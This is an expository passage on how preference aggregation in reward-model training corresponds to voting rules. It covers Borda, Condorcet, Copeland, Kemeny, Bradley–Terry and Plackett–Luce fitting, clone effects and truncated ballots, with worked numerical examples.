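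Majority methods lose accuracy in a similar way. *Partially Informed Elections* (2023) reports results for the Schulze method, which always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. With four candidates, 100 voters and φ = 0.9, the method found the true winners in 63% of cases using only each voter's top candidate and in 78% using the top two.

In the worst case, with twenty outputs and ballots that rank only the top four, pessimistic Borda selects an output whose full Borda score is 22% of the highest. No method can guarantee a higher percentage from such ballots. Ayadi and colleagues construct a case in which averaged Borda reaches only 21%. Averaged Borda therefore protects against Condorcet losers but has a slightly worse worst case by this measure. Such extreme cases hardly ever occurred in their simulations.

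These studies count how many positions a rater fills in, but with model outputs most of the work is reading. Naming the best two of fifty outputs takes as much reading as judging 25 random pairs, because the rater has to read all fifty. Random slates are therefore more attractive than the simulations suggest, unless the developer wants to know which output the most raters would rank first.

### When some outputs appear more often than others

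The slate formula assumes that every slate is equally likely, but a developer may add outputs late or collect extra comparisons for a new model. Suppose raters have compared three outputs as follows.

| Pair | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 50 | Y wins 30 to 20 |
| X and Z | 50 | Z wins 30 to 20 |
| Y and Z | 10 | 5 to 5 |

X has 40 wins in total and Y and Z have 35 each, so counting wins picks X, even though it loses to both of the others. X has the most wins only because it appeared in 100 comparisons, while Y and Z appeared in 60 each. Its win rate is 40%, compared with 58% for Y and Z.

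A Condorcet loser never has the highest win rate, however unevenly the outputs are shown to raters. It wins less than half of its comparisons with each rival, so its overall win rate is below 50%. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the outputs together win exactly half of their appearances, and at least one must have a win rate of 50% or more. A Condorcet loser also never has the highest sum of pairwise margins. In the example, this sum is −20 for X and +10 for each of the others.

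But an output can have a higher win rate because raters compare it with weak outputs more often. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and both win 90% of their comparisons with C. If raters compare A with C 10 times and B with C 100 times, A wins 69 of 110 comparisons, or 63%, and B wins 130 of 200, or 65%. B has the higher win rate, although it loses most of its comparisons with A and does no better against C.

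We can correct this by calculating the win rate for each pair separately and then averaging over rivals. A then has 75% and B 65%. This requires enough comparisons of every pair, because a rate based on two comparisons counts as much as one based on a hundred. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model is another way to adjust for the strength of rivals, but when raters disagree, its result also depends on how often each pair appears.

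### Near-duplicate outputs

Even if every pair appears equally often, the result depends on which outputs the model happened to produce. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues defines an output's Borda score as the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn comparison output. If the model produces the same answer in five different wordings, that answer makes up a larger share of the comparisons.

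In the ten-rater example, B wins under Borda by 13 to 12, although six raters prefer A to B. Suppose we add a copy of B, raters split evenly between B and its copy, and no rater changes how they rank A, B and C. A beats the copy by 6 to 4 and gains six points, while B ties with the copy and gains five, so A and B now have 18 points each. A second copy gives A 24 points and B 23, so A wins.

| Copies of B | A | B |
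|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 13 |
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 24 | 23 |

Adding a copy of A has the same effect, since it gives A five points for the tie and B four. Adding a copy of C gives A six points and B nine, which increases B's lead. B beats A exactly when C and its copies make up more than a quarter of the set. The disagreement about whether A or B should win therefore depends partly on how often the model produces outputs like C.

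Small differences between copies can also matter. If all ten raters think the copy is slightly worse than B, B gains ten points from beating it and leads A by 23 to 18. Someone who wants B to win could add a slightly worse version of B. Majority comparisons avoid this problem because extra copies of B do not change the 6-to-4 result between A and B.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study the same problem in reward models. They call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding an output very similar to an existing one barely changes the learned rewards and the two similar outputs get nearly equal rewards. They prove that the standard method, which fits a Bradley–Terry model with a penalty on large rewards, is not robust. It ranks outputs by average win rate, so, like Borda, it is sensitive to copies.

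Their solution is to give each output a weight that reflects how unusual it is. They represent outputs as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. An output's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other output. In their illustration, the space is a square with outputs at three of its corners. Two of the outputs have weights of 0.375 and the third has 0.25. If we add a fourth output close to one of the outputs weighted 0.375, those two have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other outputs lose only a little weight.

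Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two outputs' weights. The resulting rewards rank the outputs by weighted win rate, and Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust. In the ten-rater example, suppose A, B and C each have a weight of one third. If copies of B share B's third, B's weighted win rate stays at 60% and A's at 57%, however many copies there are.

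They also tested the idea on the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three kinds of raters, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward, but descriptions about art came first after the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weighted method, adding near-duplicates hardly changed the average rewards.

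The experiment shows that near-duplicates can change a reward model's preferences but, as Procaccia and colleagues note, not how often this happens in practice. Their theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas newly generated outputs often appear in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar outputs and treating each group as a single output.

Weighting removes the effect of accidental copies, but the developer still has to decide how much each kind of answer should count. Halpern and colleagues point out in their survey that the guarantee depends on how the developer represents the texts, measures distance and sets the boundaries of the space. In the ten-rater example, B wins if C's weight is above one quarter and A wins if it is below. An unusual output gets a large weight because nothing else is near it, even if it is unusual only because it is bad. In the Paris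 experiment, the space was a high-dimensional cube, most of which probably corresponds to no text a model would ever write.

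## How fitting a reward model to rankings counts votes

Developers who train a reward model split each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and adjust the model until its scores predict the pairs as well as possible. They rarely award points for positions. Besides estimating scores, this procedure resolves disagreements between raters, and in the simplest case it resolves them exactly as the Borda count does.

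### Why the fitted rewards follow Borda

Take one prompt and let each output have its own reward, free to take any value. The Bradley–Terry model gives x a probability of σ(r(x) − r(y)) of being preferred to y, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). As before, W(x, y) is the number of ballots that place x above y. Training minimizes the loss

L(r) = Σ W(x, y) · log(1 + exp(r(y) − r(x))),

summed over all ordered pairs of outputs. A term is small when the output that raters preferred has a much higher reward.

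Halpern and colleagues derive the resulting order from the first-order condition: at the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is zero. Let N(x, y) = W(x, y) + W(y, x) be the number of ballots that order the pair. The derivative with respect to r(x) is

Σ_y [N(x, y) · σ(r(x) − r(y)) − W(x, y)].

The first part of each term is x's expected number of wins over y under the model, and the second part is its actual number. At the minimum, each output's total expected wins therefore equal its total actual wins.

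If all n raters submit complete ballots, N(x, y) = n for every pair, and x's actual wins are its Borda total. Dividing by n, and adding half a win for a comparison of x with itself, gives

(Borda total of x)/n + ½ = Σ_z σ(r(x) − r(z)),

where z runs over all outputs, including x. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(x) for every output. An output with a higher Borda total must therefore have a higher reward.

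Ernst Zermelo had already found the equality of expected and actual wins in 1929, while rating tournament players. According to Halpern and colleagues, several others rediscovered or restated it, and Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the Borda result to reward models in 2024. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that reinforcement learning on these rewards selects the output with the highest Borda score if nothing holds the language model close to its original behaviour.

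The proof works only if the loss has a minimum. If one output wins all its comparisons, the loss keeps falling as that output's reward rises, so no finite rewards minimize it. Developers can prevent this by adding a small penalty on the squared rewards. The penalty adds a multiple of r(x) to the right-hand side. The right-hand side still increases with r(x), so the rewards still rank the outputs in Borda order.

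For the ten raters who ranked A, B and C, the Borda totals are 12, 13 and 5. Only differences between rewards matter, so we can set C's reward to 0. The fitted rewards are then 1.03 for A and 1.17 for B.

| Comparison | Share of raters | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 47% |
| B preferred to C | 90% | 76% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 74% |

The model gets the majority between A and B wrong, and adding more raters with the same opinions would not fix this. To match the shares of raters who prefer A to B and B to C, A's reward would have to be 0.41 above B's, and B's 2.20 above C's. A's reward would then be 2.60 above C's, and the model would predict that 93% of raters prefer A to C, but only 60% do. No three rewards fit all three shares, so the fitted model has an error on each pair, and each output's errors cancel when its shares are added up.

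Giving some pairs more weight than others can change the order. If the developer triples the weight of the A–B comparisons, A gets 1.19 and B gets 1.01. A and B tie when those comparisons count one and a half times as much as the others. This matches the threshold for near-duplicate outputs because, with three outputs, any set of pair weights affects the order in the same way as some change in how common each output is. A weight of one and a half on A–B corresponds to a share of one quarter for C. A developer who collects extra comparisons between the two leading outputs, because that decision seems hardest, can therefore change the winner even if no rater changes their mind.

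### Pairs that raters left open

A top-truncated ranking leaves some pairs unordered. The developer can count each open pair as half a win for both outputs or drop it.

With half wins, N(x, y) is again n for every pair, and x's wins add up to its averaged Borda total. The proof for complete ballots then applies unchanged, so the fitted rewards rank outputs exactly as averaged Borda does and have the properties its axioms guarantee. Pessimistic Borda has no such counterpart because it counts an open pair as a loss for both outputs, whereas the wins in a Bradley–Terry comparison always add up to one.

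If the developer drops open pairs, N(x, y) varies and the order can change. Suppose ten raters submit these ballots:

| Raters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 5 | A > {B, C} |
| 2 | B > A > C |
| 2 | B > C > A |
| 1 | C > B > A |

A and B tie at 5 to 5, A beats C by 7 to 3, and B beats C by 4 to 1.

| Treatment of open pairs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged Borda total | 12 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| Reward with half wins | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0 |
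| Reward with open pairs dropped | 0.98 | 1.08 | 0 |

Averaged Borda compares the margins over C, which are 4 for A and 3 for B, while the fit without open pairs depends on the share of comparisons with C that each output wins, which is 70% for A and 80% for B. B's share comes from only five raters, because the other five named only A.

Dropping the open pairs is reasonable if those five raters would have split between B and C as the rest did. We have no particular reason to expect that, since they are the raters who like A best. Counting half wins avoids guessing in B's favour, but it treats the five as evenly split when they may have had an opinion.

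Half wins are much harder to defend for slate rankings. If 5 of 100 raters see both X and Y and all five prefer X, giving each output half a win for each of the other 95 raters turns a unanimous result into 52.5 wins against 47.5. Dropping unseen pairs is better, as long as the slates are random.

### Why a Condorcet loser cannot get the top reward

An output that loses most of its comparisons with every rival in the fitted data can't get the highest reward, even if some pairs have far more comparisons than others. Suppose such an output x has the highest reward, alone or tied. Then σ(r(x) − r(y)) is at least ½ for every rival y, so x's predicted wins against y are at least half of their N(x, y) comparisons. But x won less than half, so every term of its first-order condition is positive, and the terms can't add up to zero.

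A penalty on squared rewards doesn't change this. When we add up the first-order conditions of all outputs, the comparison terms cancel, so the penalized rewards must sum to zero. The highest reward is therefore at least zero, so the penalty's contribution to x's condition can't be negative. By the same reasoning, an output that wins every pair can't get the lowest reward.

In the earlier example with uneven comparisons, X had the most wins although it lost to both Y and Z. Its fitted reward is 0.41 below theirs.

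The guarantee holds whether open pairs are counted as half wins or dropped, because half wins don't change the pairwise margins and dropping the pairs removes no recorded win or loss. This is consistent with the earlier result that averaged Borda is the only monotonic scoring rule that never picks a Condorcet loser, because the fit isn't a scoring rule when open pairs are dropped. It doesn't give an output a fixed number of points for its position on a ballot.

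The guarantee covers the data the developer fits, which can differ from what the raters said if the developer gives some ballots' comparisons more weight.

### Dividing by the length of the ballot

A long ranking contains more pairs than a short one, so it seems fair to divide each ballot's loss by its number of ordered pairs. Every ballot then has the same total weight. Suppose 18 raters have submitted these ballots:

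| Raters | Ballot | Ordered pairs | Weight per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A > {B, C} | 2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | B > C > A | 3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | C > B > A | 3 | 1/3 |

A loses to B and to C by 10 to 8. After the division, A has 8 × 1/2 = 4 weighted wins and 10 × 1/3 = 3.33 weighted losses against each rival. A now beats both in the fitted data and gets the top reward, 0.18 above the others. Without the division, its reward would be 0.22 below theirs.

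The effect grows with the number of outputs. With twenty outputs, a ballot that names one favourite orders 19 pairs and a complete ballot orders 190, so each comparison on the short ballot counts ten times as much. Suppose 10 of 100 raters name only A, while the other 90 rank all twenty outputs with A last and divide the higher places evenly among its rivals. A loses to every rival by 90 to 10 but still gets the highest reward. Under pessimistic Borda, which also favours short ballots, A would win here only if at least 35 of the raters named it.

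Counting each open pair as half a win for each side removes the problem, because every ballot then contributes the same number of pairs and dividing by that number has no effect. On the 18 ballots, A again comes last, as it does under averaged Borda, which gives A 16 points and each rival 19.

The InstructGPT loss divides each ranking's sum over pairs by K(K−1)/2, the number of pairs in a complete ranking of K outputs, so a nine-output ranking does not count six times as much as a four-output one. Ouyang and colleagues also processed all the pairs from one ranking together. When they had shuffled the pairs into a single dataset instead, the reward model overfitted, since each output took part in several separate updates.

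The division is mostly harmless in that setting because each labeler ranked all the outputs on the screen. Ties are the exception, since the researchers dropped tied pairs. If the divisor stays at K(K−1)/2, a ballot with ties has less total weight. But an implementation that averages the loss over the remaining pairs would give each of them more weight, repeating the error in the 18-ballot example whenever supporters of one output declare more ties than other raters do.

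Halpern and colleagues say that annotators are now usually asked to choose the better of two responses, and that rankings of larger slates are often converted into pairs. Datasets of single comparisons are safe because no ballot's weight is split between pairs. Datasets in which everyone picks one favourite from four are also safe, because every ballot orders three pairs. The risk arises when raters decide for themselves how far to rank, because their ballots can then order different numbers of pairs.

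### Fitting the whole ranking

A developer can avoid splitting the ranking by using the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of any length. It gives a ballot that ranks x₁, x₂, ..., x_k and leaves the rest unordered the probability

Π_{i=1..k} [exp(r(x_i)) / Σ_{y∈S_i} exp(r(y))],

where S_i contains x_i and every output that the rater did not place above it. Training maximizes the product of these probabilities over all ballots. The ballot A > {B, C}, for example, has probability exp(r(A)) divided by exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)).

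In this model, the rater chooses a favourite from the full set, then the best of what remains, and so on, with each choice having a probability proportional to exp(r). Adding independent Gumbel noise to each reward and sorting the results gives the same model. The model assumes that the relative chances of two outputs don't depend on which others are available, which is doubtful for near-duplicates. If a rater is equally likely to choose A or B, adding a second copy of B lowers A's chance of coming first in the model from one half to one third, although raters who prefer A to B should still prefer it to both copies.

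The model needs no assumption about how the rater would order the unranked outputs, because the probabilities of all their possible orders add up to one.

Under Plackett–Luce, the probability that x ranks above y equals the Bradley–Terry probability. This suggests that splitting rankings into pairs, called rank breaking, should recover the same rewards given enough data. Statisticians call a method that does this consistent. Azari Soufiani and colleagues, and later Khetan and Oh, studied when rank breaking is consistent.

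The main condition follows from the model. At each stage, the rater picks one output, and we record that it beat every other output still available. If the rater picks either x or y while both are available, the pick is x with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), whatever happened at earlier stages. The pairs from each stage therefore agree with Bradley–Terry on average. This remains true if the developer gives later stages less weight, or if raters decide whether to stop based on what they have already ranked.

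Recording only comparisons between neighbouring outputs on each ballot breaks the condition, because whether two outputs are neighbours depends on where the third is ranked. Suppose A, B and C have exp(r) values of 4, 2 and 1. Raters should prefer A to B two-thirds of the time, but A comes immediately above B on 47.6% of ballots and B immediately above A on 27.6%, so A wins only 63% of their neighbouring comparisons.

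Dividing by a ballot's final number of ordered pairs can break it too, because the weight of the first choice then depends on what the rater does afterwards. This causes no problem if raters stop at random or the form fixes the length. But on the 18 ballots, everyone who chose A first stopped there, so first choices of A had extra weight. Plackett–Luce fitted to the same ballots puts A 0.49 below B and C.

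These arguments depend on all raters sharing the same underlying rewards and differing only through noise. When raters' underlying rewards differ, the two methods can count the same votes differently, even on complete rankings. Suppose five raters submit A > B > C, five submit C > B > A and one submits A > C > B. B loses to both A and C by 6 to 5.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with Bradley–Terry | 0.24 | 0 | 0.12 |
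| Whole rankings with Plackett–Luce | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |

Plackett–Luce gives the top reward to B, the Condorcet loser. Its first-order condition requires the expected number of times each output is chosen while more than one remains to equal the observed number. On complete ballots of three outputs, the observed number is how often an output avoided last place, which is its veto score. B scores ten, and A and C score six each. The expected number depends on which outputs were available at each choice, so the fit is not identical to veto, but here both make the mistake of ranking the Condorcet loser first.

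Plackett–Luce uses more of the information in a ranking than splitting the ranking into pairs does, which is an advantage if its assumptions hold. If raters disagree, splitting into pairs has the better guarantee. A developer who switches between the two methods to improve statistical efficiency may also change the voting rule.

### When outputs share parameters

So far, each output's reward has been a separate parameter. A real reward model computes rewards from the text with shared parameters, so raising one output's reward also changes others. The first-order conditions then apply to the shared parameters, not to individual outputs, so the Borda order and the guarantee about Condorcet losers may no longer hold.

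A reward model whose only input is length can rank the Condorcet loser first. Suppose a prompt has answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, and the reward is a multiple of the length. Six raters submit 200 > 100 > 300, and five submit 300 > 200 > 100. The 300-word answer is the Condorcet loser, since it loses to each of the others by 6 to 5. But all eleven raters prefer 200 words to 100, and the model can fit that preference only by rewarding length. Relative to the shortest answer, the best fit gives rewards of 0, 0.25 and 0.49, which puts the 300-word answer first.

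This model can't express what the raters want, since six of them like the middle length best. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem remains even when the model can express what each rater wants. In the paper, the reward is a weighted sum of an output's features, and each rater ranks every output by a weighted sum of the same features, with their own weights. Fitting the rewards can still violate Pareto optimality, which requires that if every rater prefers x to y, then x gets the higher reward.

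It can also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires the fitted rewards to match the ranking formed by the pairwise majorities whenever some weighted sum can produce that ranking. Ge and colleagues prove both failures for a wide family of convex losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss. If each output had its own free reward and every ballot were complete, the first failure couldn't happen, because an output that every rater prefers to another always has the higher Borda total.

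Their proof uses six outputs, but four are enough if we place them as in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026). Suppose the two features are helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Output | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 |
| B | 1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Two raters care only about helpfulness and submit A > B > D > C. A third cares only about harmlessness and submits D > C > B > A. All three prefer D to C, since D is better on both features.

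The best Bradley–Terry fit gives helpfulness a weight of −0.09 and harmlessness a weight of −0.57, so it penalizes both qualities, although no rater wants less of either. The resulting rewards are 0.87 for A, 0.48 for B, 0 for C and −0.007 for D. Two of the three raters submitted A > B > D > C, and a reward equal to helpfulness would have produced that ranking. The fit fails pairwise majority consistency because it ranks D below C.

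The raters disagree about every pair except C and D, and the best compromise puts A moderately above B, and B moderately above C and D. With only two weights, the model can produce those gaps only by making both negative. The pair C and D has little influence on the fit because C and D have almost the same features. The loss is hardly higher when the model ranks them wrongly, giving D a 49.8% chance of beating C, than when it ranks them correctly, giving D 50.2%.

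In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note that one weight vector in the published proof by Ge and colleagues is wrong, but that a corrected value establishes the theorem. With the printed weights, the majority raters would not have the ranking the proof assigns them. Giving the second feature enough extra weight produces that ranking.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible reward function doesn't remove the problem in general. For rewards that are polynomials of degree d in the features, they construct an example with d(d+1) + 2 outputs, two features and three raters in which both axioms fail. That makes four outputs for a weighted sum and 112 for degree ten. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given a suitable limit on the size of the parameters, but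 there they show only that Pareto optimality fails. Their construction for a network of width two needs 27 outputs.

In each case, though, they fix the reward function's flexibility first and then choose enough outputs to make it fail. A model with billions of parameters and a handful of outputs per prompt may be close to being able to set each output's reward independently, at least on its training data. Halpern and colleagues also point out that developers often train the features together with the final layer, whereas the theory for weighted sums holds the features fixed. The theorems show that a low training loss doesn't guarantee respect for unanimous judgments, but they don't establish how often real reward models violate such judgments.

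### Choosing the comparisons

In the four-output example, large differences between features dominate the fit. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore consider the case where the developer can choose the comparisons. They use an idealized dataset in which the difference between two outputs' features always has the same length and is equally likely to point in any direction. Under suitable assumptions, a weighted-sum reward fitted to this dataset satisfies Pareto optimality, even for pairs outside the training data.

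The first-order condition for the Bradley–Terry loss shows why. It requires the model's average predicted difference to match the average preferred difference across raters. Because the comparisons cover all directions evenly, the model's average points in the direction of the fitted weights, and each rater's average points in the direction of that rater's weights. The fitted weights therefore point in the same direction as the average of the raters' weights, with each rater's weights first scaled to the same length. So if every rater prefers x to y, the fitted model also scores x above y.

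The fitted model can still give the higher reward to an output that most raters rank lower. Suppose two raters care only about helpfulness and one only about harmlessness, so the fitted weights on helpfulness and harmlessness are in the ratio 2 to 1. If X is 0.3 units more helpful than Y and 1 unit less harmless, two of the three raters prefer X. But X's reward minus Y's is proportional to 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4, so Y gets the higher reward. The third rater's large difference outweighs the other two raters' small ones, much as a large margin can outweigh a majority under Borda.

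Real outputs won't cover all directions evenly, because a language model produces some kinds of difference much more often than others. Reweighting the comparisons might bring a dataset closer to the ideal, but it would also change how much each kind of disagreement counts.

Nasipuri and colleagues keep the comparisons unchanged and relax the reward instead. They add a separate correction, or slack, to each output's weighted sum and use linear programming to find the smallest total slack that satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. If the total is zero, the weighted sum meets both requirements without correction. A positive total measures how far it falls short, but can also arise because the required gap between neighbouring rewards is too large.

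The slack works only for outputs in the training data, since nobody knows the right correction for a new one. A second program therefore also penalizes the comparisons that the weighted sum gets wrong without its slack. On the *Machine Deliberation* dataset, which labels each annotator's choices separately, the resulting weighted sum had 16.12% fewer total axiom violations than one fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss, a modest gain for a method designed to avoid them.

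### What a richer representation can fix

Most reward models first turn a prompt and an output into a list of numbers, called the representation, and then compute a reward from it. Two outputs with the same representation therefore get the same reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use this in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* to divide a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different outputs as the same, and the agreement cost arises when no single set of rewards can reproduce the preferences among the outputs that the representation distinguishes.

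Their example has three outputs in a majority cycle. Two-thirds of the judgments favour X over Y, two-thirds favour Y over Z, and two-thirds favour Z over X. A coarse representation gives X and Z the same features, so the model can't reflect the preference for Z over X. A finer one distinguishes all three, but any reward that puts X above Y and Y above Z must also put X above Z.

In both cases, the best reward is equal for all three outputs, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. Its avoidable loss is 0.057 per comparison of two different outputs. This is all agreement cost with the finer representation, but all embedding loss with the coarse one, because there X and Z together tie with Y and equal rewards reproduce the tie.

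A fitted reward model can disagree with raters even without a majority cycle. For each pair, Dong and colleagues take the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one output to the other, and add these around a loop of three outputs. Rewards can reproduce the preferences only if the sum is zero. In the ten-rater example, the sum around A, B and C is 0.41 + 2.20 − 0.41 = 2.20, although majorities prefer A to both B and C, and B to C. This mismatch made the fitted model predict that a majority would prefer B to A.

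Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds on embedding loss and agreement cost. As the representation becomes finer, the bound on embedding loss falls and the bound on agreement cost rises. They conclude that both the coarsest and the finest representation can be suboptimal. In experiments on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot answers, the measured loss and cost followed the same pattern, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate size.

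If the reward can be any function of the representation, a finer representation can't raise the lowest achievable loss, because the model can ignore the extra detail and use any reward the coarser one allowed. Any increase in agreement cost therefore comes with at least as large a fall in embedding loss. An intermediate optimum must come from something else, such as limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the reward function. The theorem itself restricts the reward function, requiring that no predicted preference be stronger than the one in the data as seen through the representation.

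In the four-output example, the model ranked D below C even though every rater preferred D. A better representation can correct that mistake, but the ten raters would still disagree about A and B.

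## Training that follows pairwise majorities instead

If each output has its own reward, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs by their Borda scores. Six of the ten raters prefer A to B, but B gets the highest fitted reward. A developer who thinks the majority should decide can change the labels, change the loss, or train the model without a reward.

### One majority label per pair

The simplest change is to take a vote on each pair before training. If more raters place x above y than y above x, the developer records a single win for x over y, discards the individual votes, and then fits the rewards as usual. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, show that the resulting rewards rank the outputs by how many other outputs each one beats. Voting theorists call this the Copeland rule.

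The proof is the same as for Borda, except that an output's actual wins are the majority contests it wins. In the ten-rater example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A gets the top reward.

A Condorcet winner beats all m−1 rivals, and no other output can beat more than m−2, so the Copeland rule always picks the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet loser beats no other output, so it can't come first. Xiao and colleagues also prove that the rule is Pareto optimal for complete ballots, because if every rater prefers x to y, then x beats y and everything that y beats.

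Incomplete rankings cause less trouble here than under a scoring rule, because the labels depend only on pairwise margins. Each pair gets one label, however many raters ordered it, so differences in ballot length can't distort the fit as they did when the developer divided by ballot length. However, a 2-to-1 vote counts as much as a 90-to-10 vote. The loss omits tied pairs, and omitting them can change the order of the other outputs, but a Condorcet winner still comes first.

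If there is a Condorcet winner, it wins every comparison in the new data, so the loss has no minimum and the developer has to stop training early or add a penalty. Suppose the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards. For the ten raters, the fit then gives these results:

| λ | A's reward minus B's | Predicted share preferring A to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 3.39 | 97% |
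| 0.001 | 5.25 | 99.5% |

The actual share is 60%. B's lead over C is the same as A's lead over B, although nine raters prefer B to C and only six prefer A to B. The labels don't record the strength of each majority, and the penalty now sets the size of the rewards. That size matters because reinforcement learning responds to how large a reward difference is as well as to its sign.

The penalty can also change the order if outputs share parameters. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example with a single voter, whose ranking could equally come from a set of consistent majority labels. Output A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 0) and C has (−0.1, 0.1), and the labels say A > C > B. Weights of 0.5 and 1 would reproduce this ranking. But if the weight vector's length is limited to 1, the best fit is about (1.00, 0.06), which gives C a reward of −0.09 and puts it below B. This fit puts most of the weight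 on the first feature because that feature separates A from the other two by a large margin. Loosening the limit enough corrects the order but makes the rewards larger.

When rewards are weighted sums of features, no choice of weights can produce certain rankings. Ge and colleagues therefore propose leximax Copeland, a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it picks the output with the highest Copeland score among those that some weighted sum could put there. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a version that never ranks an output above one that all raters prefer to it satisfies both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency.

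Pairwise majority consistency applies only if all the majorities together form a ranking, so it doesn't guarantee that a Condorcet winner is ranked first. Suppose D beats A, B and C, which beat one another in a cycle. The axiom then doesn't apply, and a method that satisfies it can still rank D last. Nasipuri and colleagues find this problem in one of their linear programs and fix it in another.

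Majority labels also require several raters for each pair, and the majority in a small sample often differs from the majority of all potential raters. If 60% of all potential raters prefer A to B, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will prefer A 65% of the time, and a majority of eleven will 75% of the time.

### When each pair has only one rater

Most preference data have one rater per pair. Xiao and colleagues argue that this helps explain why reward models work well in practice despite failing the majority axioms in theory. They assume that exactly one rater compares each pair of outputs for a prompt. Different raters may judge different pairs, and the judgments may form cycles.

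Under this assumption, each pair has only one vote, which is therefore its majority label, so the ordinary fit ranks outputs in Copeland order. If the labels contain a Condorcet winner, the fit gives it the highest reward. This is consistent with the Borda result because an output's Borda total equals its Copeland score when each pair has one vote.

The theorem concerns the collected labels, though, and their Condorcet winner may differ from the population's. Suppose the developer draws one of the ten raters at random for each pair, independently. A beats B and C with probability 0.6 each, so it wins both comparisons 36% of the time. B beats A with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.9, so it also wins both 36% of the time. C wins both 4% of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24%. The fit respects the majority in the labels every time, but it is as likely to favour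 B as A.

If one rater ranks all the outputs, as in the InstructGPT data, the labels are that rater's ranking. The fit then puts A first with probability 60% and B first with probability 40%.

A reward model also has to generalize. Suppose a dataset contains a thousand prompts that the model treats alike, each with a version of A, B and C and one randomly drawn rater per pair. Across the dataset, A beats B about 60% of the time, A beats C about 60% and B beats C about 90%. The model's best fit again puts B first. The theorem applies only if the model can fit each prompt separately, so one-rater labels seem unlikely to explain much of the success of reward models.

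The assumption also means that if the three labels are X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, the fit gives all three outputs the same reward. This violates Pareto optimality, since everyone who compared X with Y preferred X. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a result of developers not paying for more than one rater. They recommend majority labels when a developer collects several votes per pair.

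### Losses that approximate a voting rule

A developer can also keep the individual votes and change the loss. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) compares three losses. In the table, Δ is the reward of the first output minus that of the second, and v is +1 if the rater prefers the first output and −1 otherwise. The developer chooses the positive constants τ, β and λ.

| Loss | Contribution of one comparison |
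|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | log(1 + exp(−vΔ/τ)) |
| Soft Copeland | −v · tanh[β(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)] + (λ/2)Δ² |
| Soft Kemeny | σ(−vΔ/τ) |

When τ is small, the Soft Kemeny loss is close to 0 if the rewards agree with the rater and close to 1 if they disagree. The total loss therefore approximates the number of disagreements, which Kemeny's rule minimizes. An and colleagues prove that as τ approaches zero, the limit of the best-fitting rewards gives a Kemeny ranking, or the nearest ranking the model can represent. For the ten raters, A > B > C agrees with 21 of the 30 pairwise judgments and B > A > C with 19, so A comes first.

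This loss doesn't need several votes on the same prompt. If the model treats a thousand prompts alike, it can learn the majority between A and B from a single vote on each, whereas majority labels computed separately for each prompt would repeat those single votes.

The guarantee for Soft Copeland is weaker. An and colleagues prove that for a single pair, the fitted reward difference favours the majority's choice and stays finite as long as λ is positive. A second theorem links the loss to Copeland scores, but these scores count how many other outputs an output beats in the fitted rewards, not in the votes. Neither theorem shows that the fit ranks three or more outputs by the Copeland rule.

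Minimizing this loss doesn't always produce rewards that follow the pairwise majorities. Averaged over raters, each pair's tanh term is weighted in proportion to its margin, so a 90-to-10 majority counts for more than a 60-to-40 one. If λ is large, the reward differences stay small and the tanh is nearly linear. The rewards are then roughly proportional to the sums of margins, which gives the Borda order. If λ is small and β is large, the tanh is close to +1 or −1 for almost every pair, and minimizing the loss means minimizing pairwise disagreements with the raters, as Kemeny's rule does.

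In the ten-rater example, with τ = 1, β = 4 and every pair equally common, B is ahead of A by about 0.03 when λ = 1, but A is ahead of B by about 1.3 when λ = 0.01. The choice of λ therefore determines whether the Condorcet winner ranks first.

An and colleagues tested the losses on synthetic preferences among five, seven and nine outputs, with a separate reward for each output. Soft Copeland reliably found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable, but was sensitive when the majorities were close. Soft Kemeny always picked the Condorcet winner in the tests that mixed groups with different preferences, while the logistic loss often failed to. The Soft Copeland results don't show which rule the loss follows, because Copeland and Kemeny both pick the Condorcet winner when there is one.

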